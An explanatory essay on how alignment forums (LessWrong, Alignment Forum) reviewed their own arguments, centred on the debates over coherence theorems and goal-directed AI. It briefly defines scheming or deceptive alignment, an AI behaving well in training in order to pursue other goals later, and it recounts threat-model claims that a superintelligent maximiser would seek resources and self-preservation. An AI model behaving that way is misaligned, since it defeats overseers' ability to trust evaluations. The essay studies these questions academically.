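# How online forums corrected their own arguments about AI alignment, and whether this replaced peer review

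## How alignment arguments were published and checked on forums

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, including systems more capable than those people. Much of its early theory appeared as posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. No editor sent these posts to referees. Readers scored them, argued in the comments and sometimes replied with posts of their own. People who shared the authors' concern about advanced AI used the sites to criticize several arguments for why it would be dangerous, including some that were widely repeated.

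Those arguments often refer to goal-directed behaviour, which means acting consistently to bring about certain outcomes across varied situations. For example, a delivery robot shows goal-directed behaviour if it finds a way round a closed street instead of replaying a fixed list of turns.

An expected utility maximiser gives every outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest probability-weighted total. If utility equals money, such an agent prefers a 50% chance of $100 to a certain $40, because 0.5 × $100 is $50.

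Scheming, or deceptive alignment, means that an AI behaves well in training so it can pursue other goals later. Good test results would then be weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards.

### Who could publish

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about human reasoning. The site came to host so much writing on AI risk because his essays drew in readers who cared about both reasoning and AI, according to the *LessWrong FAQ* (2019) by Ruby, a member of the site's team. A new team relaunched the site in 2017–2018. Anyone can open an account and write about almost anything. Under the current rules, a team member reads each newcomer's first post or comment before it goes live, mostly to judge whether it suits the site. Since the announcement *[New] Rejected Content Section*, the public has been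 able to see what the team turns away.

The same team built the Alignment Forum for specialists. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry dates the beta version to 10 July 2018 and the official launch to 29 October 2018. The forum's guide, *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021), put membership at 50 to 100 people, drawn from organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind and their collaborators. Working on alignment professionally did not guarantee membership. The forum vetted people before admitting them, but members could then post without any review.

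Everything on the Alignment Forum also appeared on LessWrong, where outsiders could comment. A comment there reached the Alignment Forum only if a member or an administrator promoted it. From August 2021, outsiders could also submit work directly. They got a decision within three days, and rejections came with at least a sentence of explanation. In the meantime, the piece was open to everyone on LessWrong.

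### Karma, curation and comments

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. A user's karma is the total for everything they have written, and it determines how much their votes count. According to a table of vote weights by jimrandomh (one of the site's developers) and others, an ordinary vote is worth 1 point, or 2 from a user with at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which takes a longer click, is worth from 1 point for a newcomer to 16 for a user with 500,000 karma. At 25,000 karma, a strong vote is worth 10 points.

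This gives the most influence to people whom earlier readers liked. It can protect a technical discussion from casual visitors, but also make a community slow to reward someone who attacks its settled views. The FAQ asks users to upvote what they want to see more of, which may not be what they think is correct. Comments didn't get a separate vote for agreement until around July 2022, and it was still an experiment then. A high score from 2018 or 2019 is therefore good evidence that readers valued a post, but rather weak evidence that its argument was sound.

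Moderators also curated posts, in addition to the karma system. Each week they picked about three posts they considered especially well written, insightful or important, and emailed them to subscribers, who numbered more than 30,000 by January 2025. The criteria did not require moderators to check a proof or test a premise, so curation could also bring a flawed argument to more readers.

That left the comments as the main public place for finding errors. An author with enough karma (50 for a personal post, 2,000 for one on the front page) could delete comments and ban critics from the thread, though a public log recorded both. No journal gives its authors that power over referees. One reader also complained under the FAQ that early comments gather votes and stay at the top, so few people see a good comment that arrives late. An objection that took months to work out was more likely to be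 noticed as a post of its own.

### Drafts in private

Much of the checking happened in private. The question post *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* drew on its author's experience as an invited reader of AI safety drafts. These drafts often received ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, some from people who almost never wrote in public. Some comments were about typos, but many were substantive. Much of this substantive feedback never reached the published text, because the draft's author disagreed or had no room for it.

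Raymond Arnold, a developer of both sites who posts as Raemon, answered that people who represent an organisation cannot think aloud in public, and that everyone worries less about being wrong among a few chosen readers. Google Docs also let critics comment on the exact line they disputed. Another participant defended sharing drafts privately because, as an author, he could pick the best critics, promise them a serious reply and keep his embarrassing mistakes out of public view. He conceded that a hand-picked circle might become an echo chamber and that useful outsiders had trouble getting in. A third participant had learned of a couple of important drafts only by accident.

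*What do drafts look like* records that, for a time, LessWrong users could share a draft on the site but their readers could not comment on it. Later the site offered authors with at least 100 karma a free professional editor. In *PSA*, the editor, Justis, offers help with anything from grammar to "sanity checks". This is useful, but it is not review by a specialist.

The forums are hard to judge from their public pages. A post with no critical comments may have survived severe private criticism, or nobody competent may have read it closely.

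### The case for a forum instead of a journal

The Alignment Forum's founders expected these tools to do better than a journal. In their launch statement of October 2018, Oliver Habryka and the rest of the development team wrote that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a conference or a journal. With the internet, they thought a forum could review work faster and more fully, and so help a young field settle its standards. They offered no data for this forecast. The 2021 guide repeated the idea but defined peer review more narrowly, as the "distributed rating of quality". Ratings help sort posts but don't by themselves show which step of an argument fails.

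By March 2018, Arnold had already published *Musings on LessWrong Peer Review*, which described his conversations with Habryka and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz about what the site should treat as its canon. Arnold and Mowshowitz took the word to mean famous works that people should know for their historical role. Habryka took it to mean the best available reference on a subject, which a better one could replace. Errors matter a great deal under Habryka's meaning, and Arnold thought ordinary science handled them badly, because an idea that has passed peer review and entered the textbooks is hard to remove, even after replications fail. He concluded that a community should be careful about what it admits and might try to build a system that rewards people for removing things, though he thought the second task was probably harder.

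According to Arnold, the purpose of peer review is to highlight the best work and to force authors to face feedback that improves their thinking. He wanted a reliable way for the community to develop and vet its own ideas, and had no interest in matching the prestige of journals.

The comments were friendly but raised objections. One reader thought the label "peer review" was a mistake, since peer review in science seemed either hugely time-consuming or close to random for papers that were neither brilliant nor terrible. The reply was that the title expressed an ambition to be visibly good, as science tries to be, without copying its procedure. Another commenter objected to adding ever higher thresholds, because a first draft and a canonical statement serve different purposes and someone has to turn one into the other. The thread's model for that work was Scott Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's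 law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measures once people aim at it. Readers supplied examples that were added to Garrabrant's post, and someone later reworked the post into a formal paper.

Another objection was that reviewers can judge rigour at publication but importance only with time. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) makes a similar point about AI conferences, where reviewers have no reliable ground truth for novelty and significance when they must decide. The discussion in Arnold's thread leaned towards reviewing work about six months after publication. LessWrong later created an annual review of posts at least a year old, which *Please Critique Things for the Review!* describes as the pruning stage of the site's work.

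Voting also drew complaints. One commenter said that an author could spend weeks on a post and be downvoted by someone who had read one paragraph. He had kept an unorthodox contest entry off LessWrong because he feared reflexive downvotes. He had emailed friends for comments on the draft, and more than 70 percent of them responded. After the entry won $2,000, he asked the public for feedback and got three short comments. This is one anecdote, but it fits what others said about private drafts.

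One comment concerned what happens after someone finds a mistake. If fifty people had endorsed a popular post and a reader then noticed that its main source concluded the opposite of what the post reported, the site had no way to reach those fifty people. Participants suggested notifying everyone who had upvoted a post when a strong critique appeared, or putting a red warning on every page that linked to a retracted post. Arnold had planned follow-up posts on criticism and tools, but later added a note that he never wrote them.

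### What peer review is meant to do

*The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts* (Augusteijn, Wicherts and colleagues, 2026) describes how peer review works at a typical journal. An editor screens a manuscript and invites reviewers, who assess it independently and recommend a decision. The editor then guides any revision and makes the final decision.

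Peer review decides which work gets scarce space and attention, and it looks for errors. Ross-Hellauer (2017), in *What is open peer review?*, separates these two functions, since how interesting a paper is doesn't determine whether it is sound, and some journals now ask reviewers only about soundness. *The Peer Review Process* (2024) stresses that review should also improve the work, including work the journal rejects. Finally, review certifies papers, so that readers who cannot check a paper take its acceptance as a reason to trust it. *Peer review: the imprimatur of scientific publication* (2024) cites a survey in which about 4,000 researchers ranked peer review as the most important factor in whether scientific information deserves trust.

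Karma and curation helped select posts, as peer review helps select papers, and comments on drafts and published posts could expose errors and improve the text. The forums were weakest at certification, because outsiders could not easily tell a post that experts had examined from one that was popular.

Kent Anderson, a publisher of scientific journals, argued in The Scholarly Kitchen's *The problems with calling comments post publication peer review* (2012) that open comments should not be called peer review. He objected that nobody checks whether the commenters are peers or assigns them the task, and that they follow no common standard. His main evidence was a four-month trial in 2006 in which *Nature* put 71 papers up for open comment and 33 received none.

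The Alignment Forum partly escaped this criticism. Its members were specialists, and by 2021 it had about 9,000 comments on 2,000 posts, an average of four to five per post. However, *An alignment journal*, by the people behind a later journal for the field, describes forum feedback as fast but very uneven, with deep expert review often missing for all but the most popular work.

### Four tests

Each case of forum criticism can face the same questions:

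1. Did someone on the forums find the flaw?
2. How soon after publication did they find it?
3. Did the author respond, and amend or withdraw the claim where it failed?
4. Did later writing stop relying on the flawed step?

Even a highly upvoted objection does not prove that an argument is flawed. Where critics and defenders still disagree, a case shows at most that the argument's weak point was identified publicly.

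Formal publishing sets a modest standard for how quickly errors are corrected. Besançon, Bik and two colleagues found problems in published papers and then struggled to get journals to amend or retract them, as they report in *Correction of scientific literature* (2022). Machine-learning conferences had no official process for correcting an accepted paper, according to the position paper *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025).

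Forum authors also have less excuse than journal authors for leaving a refuted claim standing, because they can reply the same day and edit the post itself. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, a paper from a project on researchers' lost confidence in their own findings, reports that scientists who tried to correct their own articles met delay and reluctance from journals. Many scientists also avoid retraction because the public associates it with fraud.

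Even formal retraction, about the strongest signal a journal can send, does not stop people from citing a paper. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, followed more than 3,000 retracted papers and a matched group of papers that were not retracted. Citations of the retracted papers fell by about 60 percent, from about five a year to two, while citations of the others rose from four to five. A forum post that loses an argument usually carries no such notice, and people may keep linking to it for historical interest or to disagree with it. Links and citations are therefore a poor measure of whether people accepted a correction. A better measure is whether the conclusions of later posts and papers still depend on the step that the critics attacked.

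## Does coherent choice imply goal-directed behaviour? Rohin Shah's 2018 objection

Decision theorists have long argued that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose things it values and get nothing in return. Building on this, writers on AI risk reasoned that a very capable AI would avoid such losses and so would act like an expected utility maximiser, which could be extremely dangerous if it had the wrong utility function. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah accepted the mathematics but denied that it shows an AI will have goals. Shah worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and shared the worry about advanced AI.

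### The money pump

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose the agent starts with an apple and $10, and will pay one cent for any swap it likes. A trader offers it a quince for the apple and a cent, then a pear for the quince and a cent, then an apple for the pear and a cent. The agent wanted each trade, but it now has the apple it started with and $9.97. After 100 rounds, it has the same apple and $7.00.

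No set of numbers can describe these preferences. The apple's number would have to be higher than the pear's, the pear's higher than the quince's, and the quince's higher than the apple's, so the apple's number would have to be higher than itself. Any consistent ranking of the three fruits stops the losses, and the argument gives no reason to choose one ranking over another.

Steve Omohundro, an early writer on AI risk, told the same story about taxis. In the version given in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, someone prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland, and so wastes a lot of money on rides. Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* argued that AI systems would turn their goals into utility functions and then protect those functions from change.

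Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the fullest popular account in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which he wrote for Arbital, an online encyclopedia. He called a strategy dominated if some other strategy does strictly better, and he extended the idea from fruit to gambles. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference means that

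u($1 million) > 0.9 × u($5 million).

The second means that 0.5 × u($1 million) < 0.45 × u($5 million). Doubling both sides gives

u($1 million) < 0.9 × u($5 million),

which contradicts the first.

Yudkowsky showed how the contradiction could cost a person two cents. A switch selects either a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, and it starts on the certain million. The person receives the selected option if a coin lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. Before the toss, the person is therefore choosing between a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of $5 million. They prefer the second, so they pay a cent to move the switch. If the coin lands tails, they now prefer the certain million and pay another cent to move the switch back.

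These were illustrations, as Yudkowsky said, and the actual theorems are harder. (In 2023, Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* took up the separate dispute over whether they establish what Yudkowsky reported.) Yudkowsky also granted that perfect coherence takes too much computation. But he argued that an AI much smarter than people should catch any inconsistency they could, so it should at least look coherent to them. He therefore recommended picturing an advanced AI, by default, in terms of probabilities and utilities.

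In a stronger version of the argument that Shah had often heard, superintelligent agents will be rational, so they will satisfy the axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. These axioms are a few rules for choosing between gambles, and according to the theorem, anyone who obeys them chooses as if maximising expected utility. The AI will therefore be an expected utility maximiser, so it will seek things that help with almost any goal, such as resources and its own survival, and kill everyone in the process.

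### A robot that only twitches

Shah's objection starts from an agent's policy, the complete rule for what it does after any possible history. A history is everything the agent has observed and done. For any policy at all, one can write down this utility function over whole histories:

U(history) = 1 if every action in the history is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise.

Following the policy guarantees a utility of 1, and no alternative scores higher. The policy therefore maximises expected utility, whatever it is.

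Shah's example was a robot that only twitches. Suppose it twitches left or right at each of three steps, which allows eight possible sequences. If it goes left, right, left, we can assign that sequence a utility of 1 and the other seven a utility of 0. The robot is then a perfect expected utility maximiser, even though it isn't trying to do anything.

Shah's original formula gave one point for each action that matched the policy. A reader who had co-written the paper where Shah found the construction noticed a small flaw, which is that this can reward disobeying the policy. For example, a robot's policy might be to twitch at every step, when a power surge will destroy its motor if it twitches at step two. Obeying the policy earns two points before the robot breaks, while sitting still at step two and then twitching until step ten earns nine. The formula above fixes this by giving no points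 after the first departure from the policy. Shah agreed, and explained that he had been assuming a robot that runs forever.

Another reader worried that a twitching robot might seize resources so it could keep twitching. Shah agreed that a robot that wants to twitch could be dangerous, but he meant something like a random number generator wired to motors. If such a robot breaks down, the utility function that fits its behaviour is one that assigned a utility of 1 to breaking down at that moment.

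By the same reasoning, the fruit trader has lost nothing by its own standards if it values the exact history in which it trades its way back to the apple and pays three cents. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) explained the objection with an everyday example. Someone pays to fly to Paris, then pays to fly home. The airline has not money-pumped them, because they wanted the trip.

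Shah argued that even a twitching robot could, in principle, be intelligent. It might have an excellent model of the world and know how to bring about many different outcomes, without that knowledge ever affecting what it does.

### What the objection breaks

Shah's objection is that an AI can maximise the expected value of some utility function without being goal-directed. Every system, even a rock, maximises the expected value of some utility function, so this property can't distinguish dangerous systems from harmless ones.

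Shah later added an argument that does not rely on a construction. If a superintelligent AI would be dangerous in the real world, it would presumably also be dangerous in a world without chance, where it could predict everything. In that world, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires only that an agent that chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C, and it would be very strange if human extinction followed from that.

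He also thought people had misdescribed the danger of a slightly wrong utility function. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to all others, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. The worst this error can cause is a stubbed toe. Small errors become catastrophic when they affect a broad goal that a capable system pursues everywhere, so the warning should be about slightly wrong goals.

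Much of the case for AI risk survives Shah's objection. The objection doesn't affect Omohundro's paper, because that paper defines an AI as a system with goals and works out what follows. Shah expected an AI with an explicitly programmed utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, since such a function would have to be fairly simple. He also agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot, and in his next post he discussed why people might want AI systems with goals. But these are claims about engineers and what they will find useful, so they need evidence that a theorem about rational choice doesn't supply.

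Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined the dispute in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (February 2019). He thought Shah was broadly correct but that the issue was more complicated than Shah had made it seem. He later added a note saying he had lost confidence in his two definitions, though not in the overall argument.

Some readers doubted that Yudkowsky had ever made the faulty inference. One reviewer accepted Shah's mathematics but read Yudkowsky as claiming only that expected utility is the right way to model an agent *if* it is goal-directed. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* supports this reading fairly well. It repeats that coherence does not dictate what anyone should want, and it hedges its conclusion about AI with "by default and barring special cases".

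Shah answered that readers came away believing the stronger claim, whether or not the original arguments made it. He had done so himself, and wished he could have read his own post two years earlier. His main example was Yudkowsky's talk *AI Alignment: Why It's Hard, and Where to Start*. Yudkowsky mentions in the talk that the AI has been programmed to care about certain objects, but a listener could easily miss that this is an assumption on which the rest depends. The error was therefore clearest in the version of the argument that people repeated to each other.

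### Which systems are worth describing this way?

In December 2019 Ronny Fernandez replied with a post, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed a connection. He argued that although anyone can describe a twitching robot as a utility maximiser, doing so would be silly. He proposed that a system is goal-directed when treating it as a utility maximiser is the best available way to predict it.

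Treating a system as goal-directed can make its behaviour easier to predict. Someone facing a chess program could work through its source code by hand to find its next move, but would usually do better to ask what move would help it win. Treating a system as goal-directed can also give a shorter description of its behaviour, though it does not for the twitching robot. A programmer could predict that robot with a few lines that print "twitch" repeatedly. A program that simulated the universe, worked out the consequences of every possible twitch, and picked the ones that the artificial utility function rewards would be far longer and predict nothing extra. According to Fernandez, the choice of programming language changes such comparisons by at most a fixed amount.

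The proposal explains why Shah's robot seems like a cheat, but Shah objected that it proves too much as an argument for AI risk. Many of his relatives understand their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want things, yet those laptops pose no risk of a takeover. He had discussed a similar definition in the preceding post of his series, and he saw Fernandez's post as compatible with his own because it based the case for risk on goal-directedness rather than utility maximisation. A reply to Shah defended the definition on the grounds that it was meant to cover mice too, and would have failed if it implied that mice are dangerous. On this view, the danger grows with the power of the optimiser that best models the system.

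Another commenter found the definition hard to use. Suppose someone proposes a design for an advanced AI and wants to know whether it would deceive people. To find out whether utility maximisation is the best model of the AI, they would have to work out how it behaves, and by then they could already tell whether it would deceive people.

Fernandez's definition of goal-directedness also left open whether advanced systems would have it, which is the question that matters most for AI. He believed that people would do best to model most systems smarter than themselves as utility maximisers, or something close, but he deferred the argument for this to another post.

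### May outcomes be whole histories?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, criticised the construction itself, calling the claim that all behaviour can be rationalised as expected utility maximisation "wildly misleading". Yudkowsky had republished his own text on LessWrong in 2019, and Wentworth wrote this when reviewing it for the site's annual review of that year's posts.

Wentworth argued that coherence theorems are about systems that don't waste resources. In the pizza version of the money pump, which Yudkowsky used, the resource is money. The agent cares about pennies only for what they can buy, so it loses something when it pays to trade in a circle and ends up with the pizza it started with. If the agent could have preferences over entire histories, it might like spending pennies in that order, and then nothing would count as waste. Wentworth thought the theorems rule out this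 freedom, and that they apply to real systems because limited resources are everywhere, so that even a bacterium has to use its energy efficiently.

Shah, who had read Yudkowsky's text before writing his own post, replied that this was the extra assumption he had been asking for. Someone has to argue that there are resources the AI doesn't care about for their own sake, and he thought Yudkowsky's talk had assumed this without saying so. He put the chance that any specific theorem would change his mind at about 2%.

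They then agreed on more than their opening comments suggested. Shah conceded that his slogan about all behaviour was misleading on its own. He accepted that expected utility maximisation has content as a description if we know what a system would have done in other circumstances, and that coherence theorems can be informative about a particular system when it is obvious which resources matter. He said that if knowing a system's behaviour in other circumstances did imply goal-directedness in some sense, he would change the title to say that coherence arguments do not imply AI risk, and the post would be effectively the same.

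Wentworth conceded that the theorems don't rule out useful AI tools without goals, and said that the two of them basically agreed. He also pointed out problems with his own side's theorems. An idealised financial market, for example, wastes nothing but doesn't generally behave like a single expected utility maximiser. He thought nobody had yet found the right coherence theorem.

Wentworth and David Lorell returned to the question in 2024 with *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, which considers an agent that cares only about the final state of the world, in a setting without chance. For example, a robot might be able to move between a kitchen and a hall at every step but always stay where it is. If this policy is optimal, ending in the kitchen must be at least as good as ending in the hall, because a robot that starts in the kitchen could reach the hall but doesn't. For the same reason, when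 the robot starts in the hall, ending there must be at least as good as ending in the kitchen. The policy can therefore be optimal only if both endings are equally good, in which case every other policy is optimal too.

Under Shah's construction, this robot counts as a perfect maximiser, because the utility function can reward each act of staying put. If the utility function counts only where the robot ends up, coherence rules out some behaviour. Wentworth and Lorell concluded that coherence meaningfully constrains agents that plan to affect things far away in time or space. They attributed the usual "anything is a utility maximiser" objection to ignorance of what coherence means, but exempted Shah in a footnote because he had known the phrase was misleading and used it to make a different point.

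The first commenter asked why, if the theorem applies only to systems that care about certain kinds of outcome, a superintelligence would be one of them. Wentworth answered that a system can't make and carry out long-term plans without being at least roughly a maximiser of this kind. He also thought developers would train AI to make efficient use of the resources that people care about. The commenter accepted that training would strongly shape an AI's preferences, but thought that having preferences about a resource was far from relentlessly maximising it.

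Restricting outcomes to final states gives the mathematics some force, but the argument then depends on the claim that advanced AI will care about final states, which is still Shah's point. He had told another reader under his own post that he wanted to know why an AI would have preferences over states of the world. If someone gave him a good reason, he was prepared to believe the AI would be goal-directed.

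### Coherence as a pressure

In her March 2021 reply, Grace gave up on logical proof and argued from probability. She agreed that coherence excludes no behaviour, but thought it could still make some kinds of behaviour more likely.

She also distinguished what an agent does from what goes on inside it. For example, two couples might be sitting in parked cars, one enjoying the evening and the other unable to agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once they settle the argument. Similarly, an outside observer can always find a utility function that makes an AI look coherent, even when the AI's actual preferences conflict and push it to change.

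Her more realistic case was an assistant that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for a version with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for evening-only use. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the morning classes. An observer could say that the assistant valued this exact sequence of trades. But if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it weighs the two. Its makers have the same reason to change that weighting, and a competitor that wastes less money may replace the assistant.

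Grace expected such revisions to make agents more goal-directed. An agent that will trade anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one is likely to settle on a single rate, such as twelve, and much less likely to start valuing one precise sequence of red and blue balls. Once it stops working against itself, it will also waste less and produce more of the outcomes it already tended toward. She thought very few starting points would lead to anything like the twitching robot.

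She acknowledged that the argument has limits. People have been around for hundreds of thousands of years and still make the inconsistent choices about $1 million and $5 million. An agent that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays is coherent, so it is under no internal pressure to change. A system with nothing like preferences may be under no pressure at all.

Shah replied under the copy that KatjaGrace posted on LessWrong. He wrote that she had mistaken his target, though he suspected that most readers had made the same mistake. He thought the coherence argument works fine if one assumes that an AI cares about reasonably simple things. He was attacking the claim that an AI must care about something *because* it is superintelligent, which didn't seem obvious to him. He doubted that a superintelligent expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists, would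 care about anything, and he was unsure about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time.

Grace then separated two meanings of having goals. An AI weakly has goals if outcomes sometimes influence its decisions, and strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. Her argument was about how an AI moves from weak goals to strong ones, and Shah's was about how an intelligent AI comes to have even weak goals. Shah agreed with this account and granted that her argument was relevant and made sense, though neither of them knew how strong the pressure was. Two weeks after her original post, Grace wrote up the result for AI Impacts, her research group, and Shah commented "Looks good to me" on the summary.

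The AI Impacts page grants that coherence does not logically require goal-directedness, and says that the pressure towards it may be so weak that it often makes no difference. An agent will reform itself only if it can detect the inconsistency in its preferences and change them, and if the possible loss is large enough to be worth avoiding. It must also treat the loss as a reason to change, rather than conclude that losing money is good because each trade was good.

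Ngo did not join the agreement. Grace had defined coherence partly by an agent's internal preferences, but in a footnote she explained preferences by the actions they tend to produce. This brought back the behavioural definition that Shah had shown to be empty. Ngo therefore didn't call her claim false, but said he didn't know what it meant for a real agent to be an expected utility maximiser, and he thought nobody else did either.

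Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character, who dies when the number reaches zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points, which have something to do with real health, but the points don't measure the human body. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that a proof that doctors should treat patients as if they had health points would be a great advance for emergency medicine. Ngo accepted that health points might help doctors decide whom to treat first, but said they would be useless for designing an artificial liver. He thought people who used coherence theorems to reason about the design of advanced AI were making a similar mistake.

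### Did the correction work?

Someone on the forums found the flaw, but academic philosophers had found it earlier. Shah said from the start that he had seen the construction before. He later read a philosophy paper, *Rational preference*, and reported that it had basically all the technical content of his post. *Rational preference* warned that the axioms of decision theory become trivial if preferences can distinguish outcomes finely enough. A referee who knew that literature could have raised the problem before any forum post appeared.

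Shah's objection came about a year after Yudkowsky wrote his text, which is quick by academic standards. But the argument had been circulating for longer, and judging by Shah's own experience, it misled at least some careful readers for a couple of years.

The record is mixed on whether authors amended their claims. Yudkowsky's text appeared on LessWrong in 2019, after Shah's objection, with the same conclusion and no discussion of utilities over whole histories. On the weaker reading he had nothing to retract, though a sentence about the missing assumption would have prevented much of the confusion. Shah was more willing to revise. Rob Bensinger suggested under Grace's post that "imply" misled people, since in ordinary speech it can mean "make likely", and proposed "entail". LessWrong's *Coherence Arguments*, an index of the debate, now lists Shah's post as *Coherence arguments do not entail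 goal-directed behavior*. Shah did not change his view of the theorem, but he came to expect powerful systems to be more goal-directed than he had when he wrote the post, because he had come to think that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by rewarding it, might well produce advanced AI.

Later writers only partly stopped relying on the bad inference. A year after his post, Shah was sad that it was still important, because he didn't think the community believed it yet. By the time of his exchange with Wentworth, he reported hearing the inference less often, though it still happened. In 2023, Thornley still described the argument in *There are no coherence theorems* as one that writers typically extend to goal-directedness and the pursuit of power. That year Oliver Habryka, the LessWrong developer, called Grace's post the best thing to link to on the subject. He still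 saw many people stretch coherence arguments too far, and others dismiss them completely.

Some of that dismissal came from the correction. Wentworth thought many readers had taken from Shah's post that coherence arguments hardly ever apply to real systems, which Shah had not claimed. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a critique of Yudkowsky's record, used his coherence arguments as one of its examples. After comments from Shah and another reader, its author added that the arguments could be read more positively, and that the example needed more caveats or should be removed.

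Years later, a defender of the original argument complained under Shah's post on Twitter that the objection had missed the point. Reinforcement learning rewards an AI according to the outcomes it reaches, the defender wrote, so training would remove any preference for going in circles. Another participant replied that this was a good argument, and that it supplied the premise Shah had said was missing. It gives a reason to expect that outcomes will matter to the AI, based on how companies train AI systems rather than on the theorems.

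## Do coherence theorems exist? Elliott Thornley's 2023 objection

Shah and his critics disagreed about what follows if an AI maximises expected utility. They mostly took for granted that mathematical theorems show any other kind of agent is liable to follow a dominated strategy, and so lose things it values and get nothing in return. In February 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through the theorems people cited for this claim in his post *There are no coherence theorems* and found that none of them proves it.

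Thornley traced the claim about theorems to a 2007 paper by Steve Omohundro, so it had circulated for about fifteen years. In an appendix, he quoted versions of it from fourteen papers, posts and talks. He included Shah's post and Katja Grace's reply because both writers had repeated the claim while disputing what it implies.

### What the theorems assume

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem rests on four axioms about preferences between gambles:

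- **Completeness:** given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if X is better than Y, then a 30% chance of X, with Z otherwise, is better than a 30% chance of Y, with Z otherwise. The same goes for any other probability between 0 and 1.
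- **Continuity:** if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

An agent that breaks an axiom is not an expected utility maximiser, but the theorem does not establish whether it will ever lose anything as a result. Thornley pointed out that two other results on the usual list, Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, have the same form. Savage's main addition is to derive the agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of taking them as given.

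Dutch book arguments do concern losses. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance of no rain. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for another worth $1 if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and collect $1 whatever the weather, so they are certain to lose 20 cents. This is a good reason to have probabilities that add up to 100%, but it doesn't limit what a person may want. Cox's theorem is also only about beliefs.

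The complete class theorem comes closest to what people needed. It applies to an agent that picks a policy for responding to whatever it observes. A policy is undominated if no alternative does better in some circumstances and worse in none. The theorem says that the undominated policies are exactly those that maximise expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the circumstances. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are already complete and transitive, so it can't show that an agent without complete preferences will lose anything.

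Omohundro had tried to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern result from the avoidance of losses alone. Thornley found that Omohundro had overlooked completeness, and had therefore treated preferences without cycles as a full ranking. For example, an agent that prefers apples to pears but cannot compare either with a concert ticket has no cycle in its preferences, yet it does not rank all three options.

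A better defence appeared in 2022 in the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments*, which argues for all four axioms. Most of the posts on Thornley's list were older than the book, so they could not have relied on it. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity also assume completeness, so they all fail if completeness does.

### The egg and the wedding album

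Thornley argued that an agent can pick arbitrarily between two options without regarding them as equally good. This was an answer to the idea that completeness is trivial because an agent facing two options has to do something. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defended completeness on roughly these grounds, warning that an agent without complete preferences may have no way to decide between two actions.

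To test whether someone who prefers neither of two options is indifferent between them, Thornley proposed making one option slightly better. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first pot once it contains $11. Now suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they still have no preference when a dollar is added to the egg, they were never indifferent. They have what Thornley called a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

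The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 how a gap could leave an agent worse off. Suppose the agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, but can't compare the album with either. It starts with the egg and the dollar. A trader offers the album in exchange, and the agent might accept, since it doesn't prefer what it has. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and the agent might accept again, since it doesn't prefer the album. The agent would then have the egg without the dollar, and this could happen even if it knew from the start what the trader would offer.

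The agent doesn't have to make both trades. It can follow Thornley's rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. When the agent swaps A for B, it turns down A. A-minus is worse than A, so the agent then refuses to trade B for A-minus. It doesn't prefer A-minus to B, so refusing doesn't leave it worse off by its own standards.

He also argued that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the rule forbids B, which could cause trouble if C is worse than B. But C would then also be worse than A, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A. The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows the offers in advance, and that it can predict its own later choices. In the egg example, the agent only has to remember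 what it gave up.

Gustafsson had a stronger money pump, based on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still ahead. That may be a sound principle of rationality, but predicting what AI will do requires a different claim, that advanced AI will in fact ignore the options it has passed up. Any AI that follows Thornley's rule is a counterexample to that claim.

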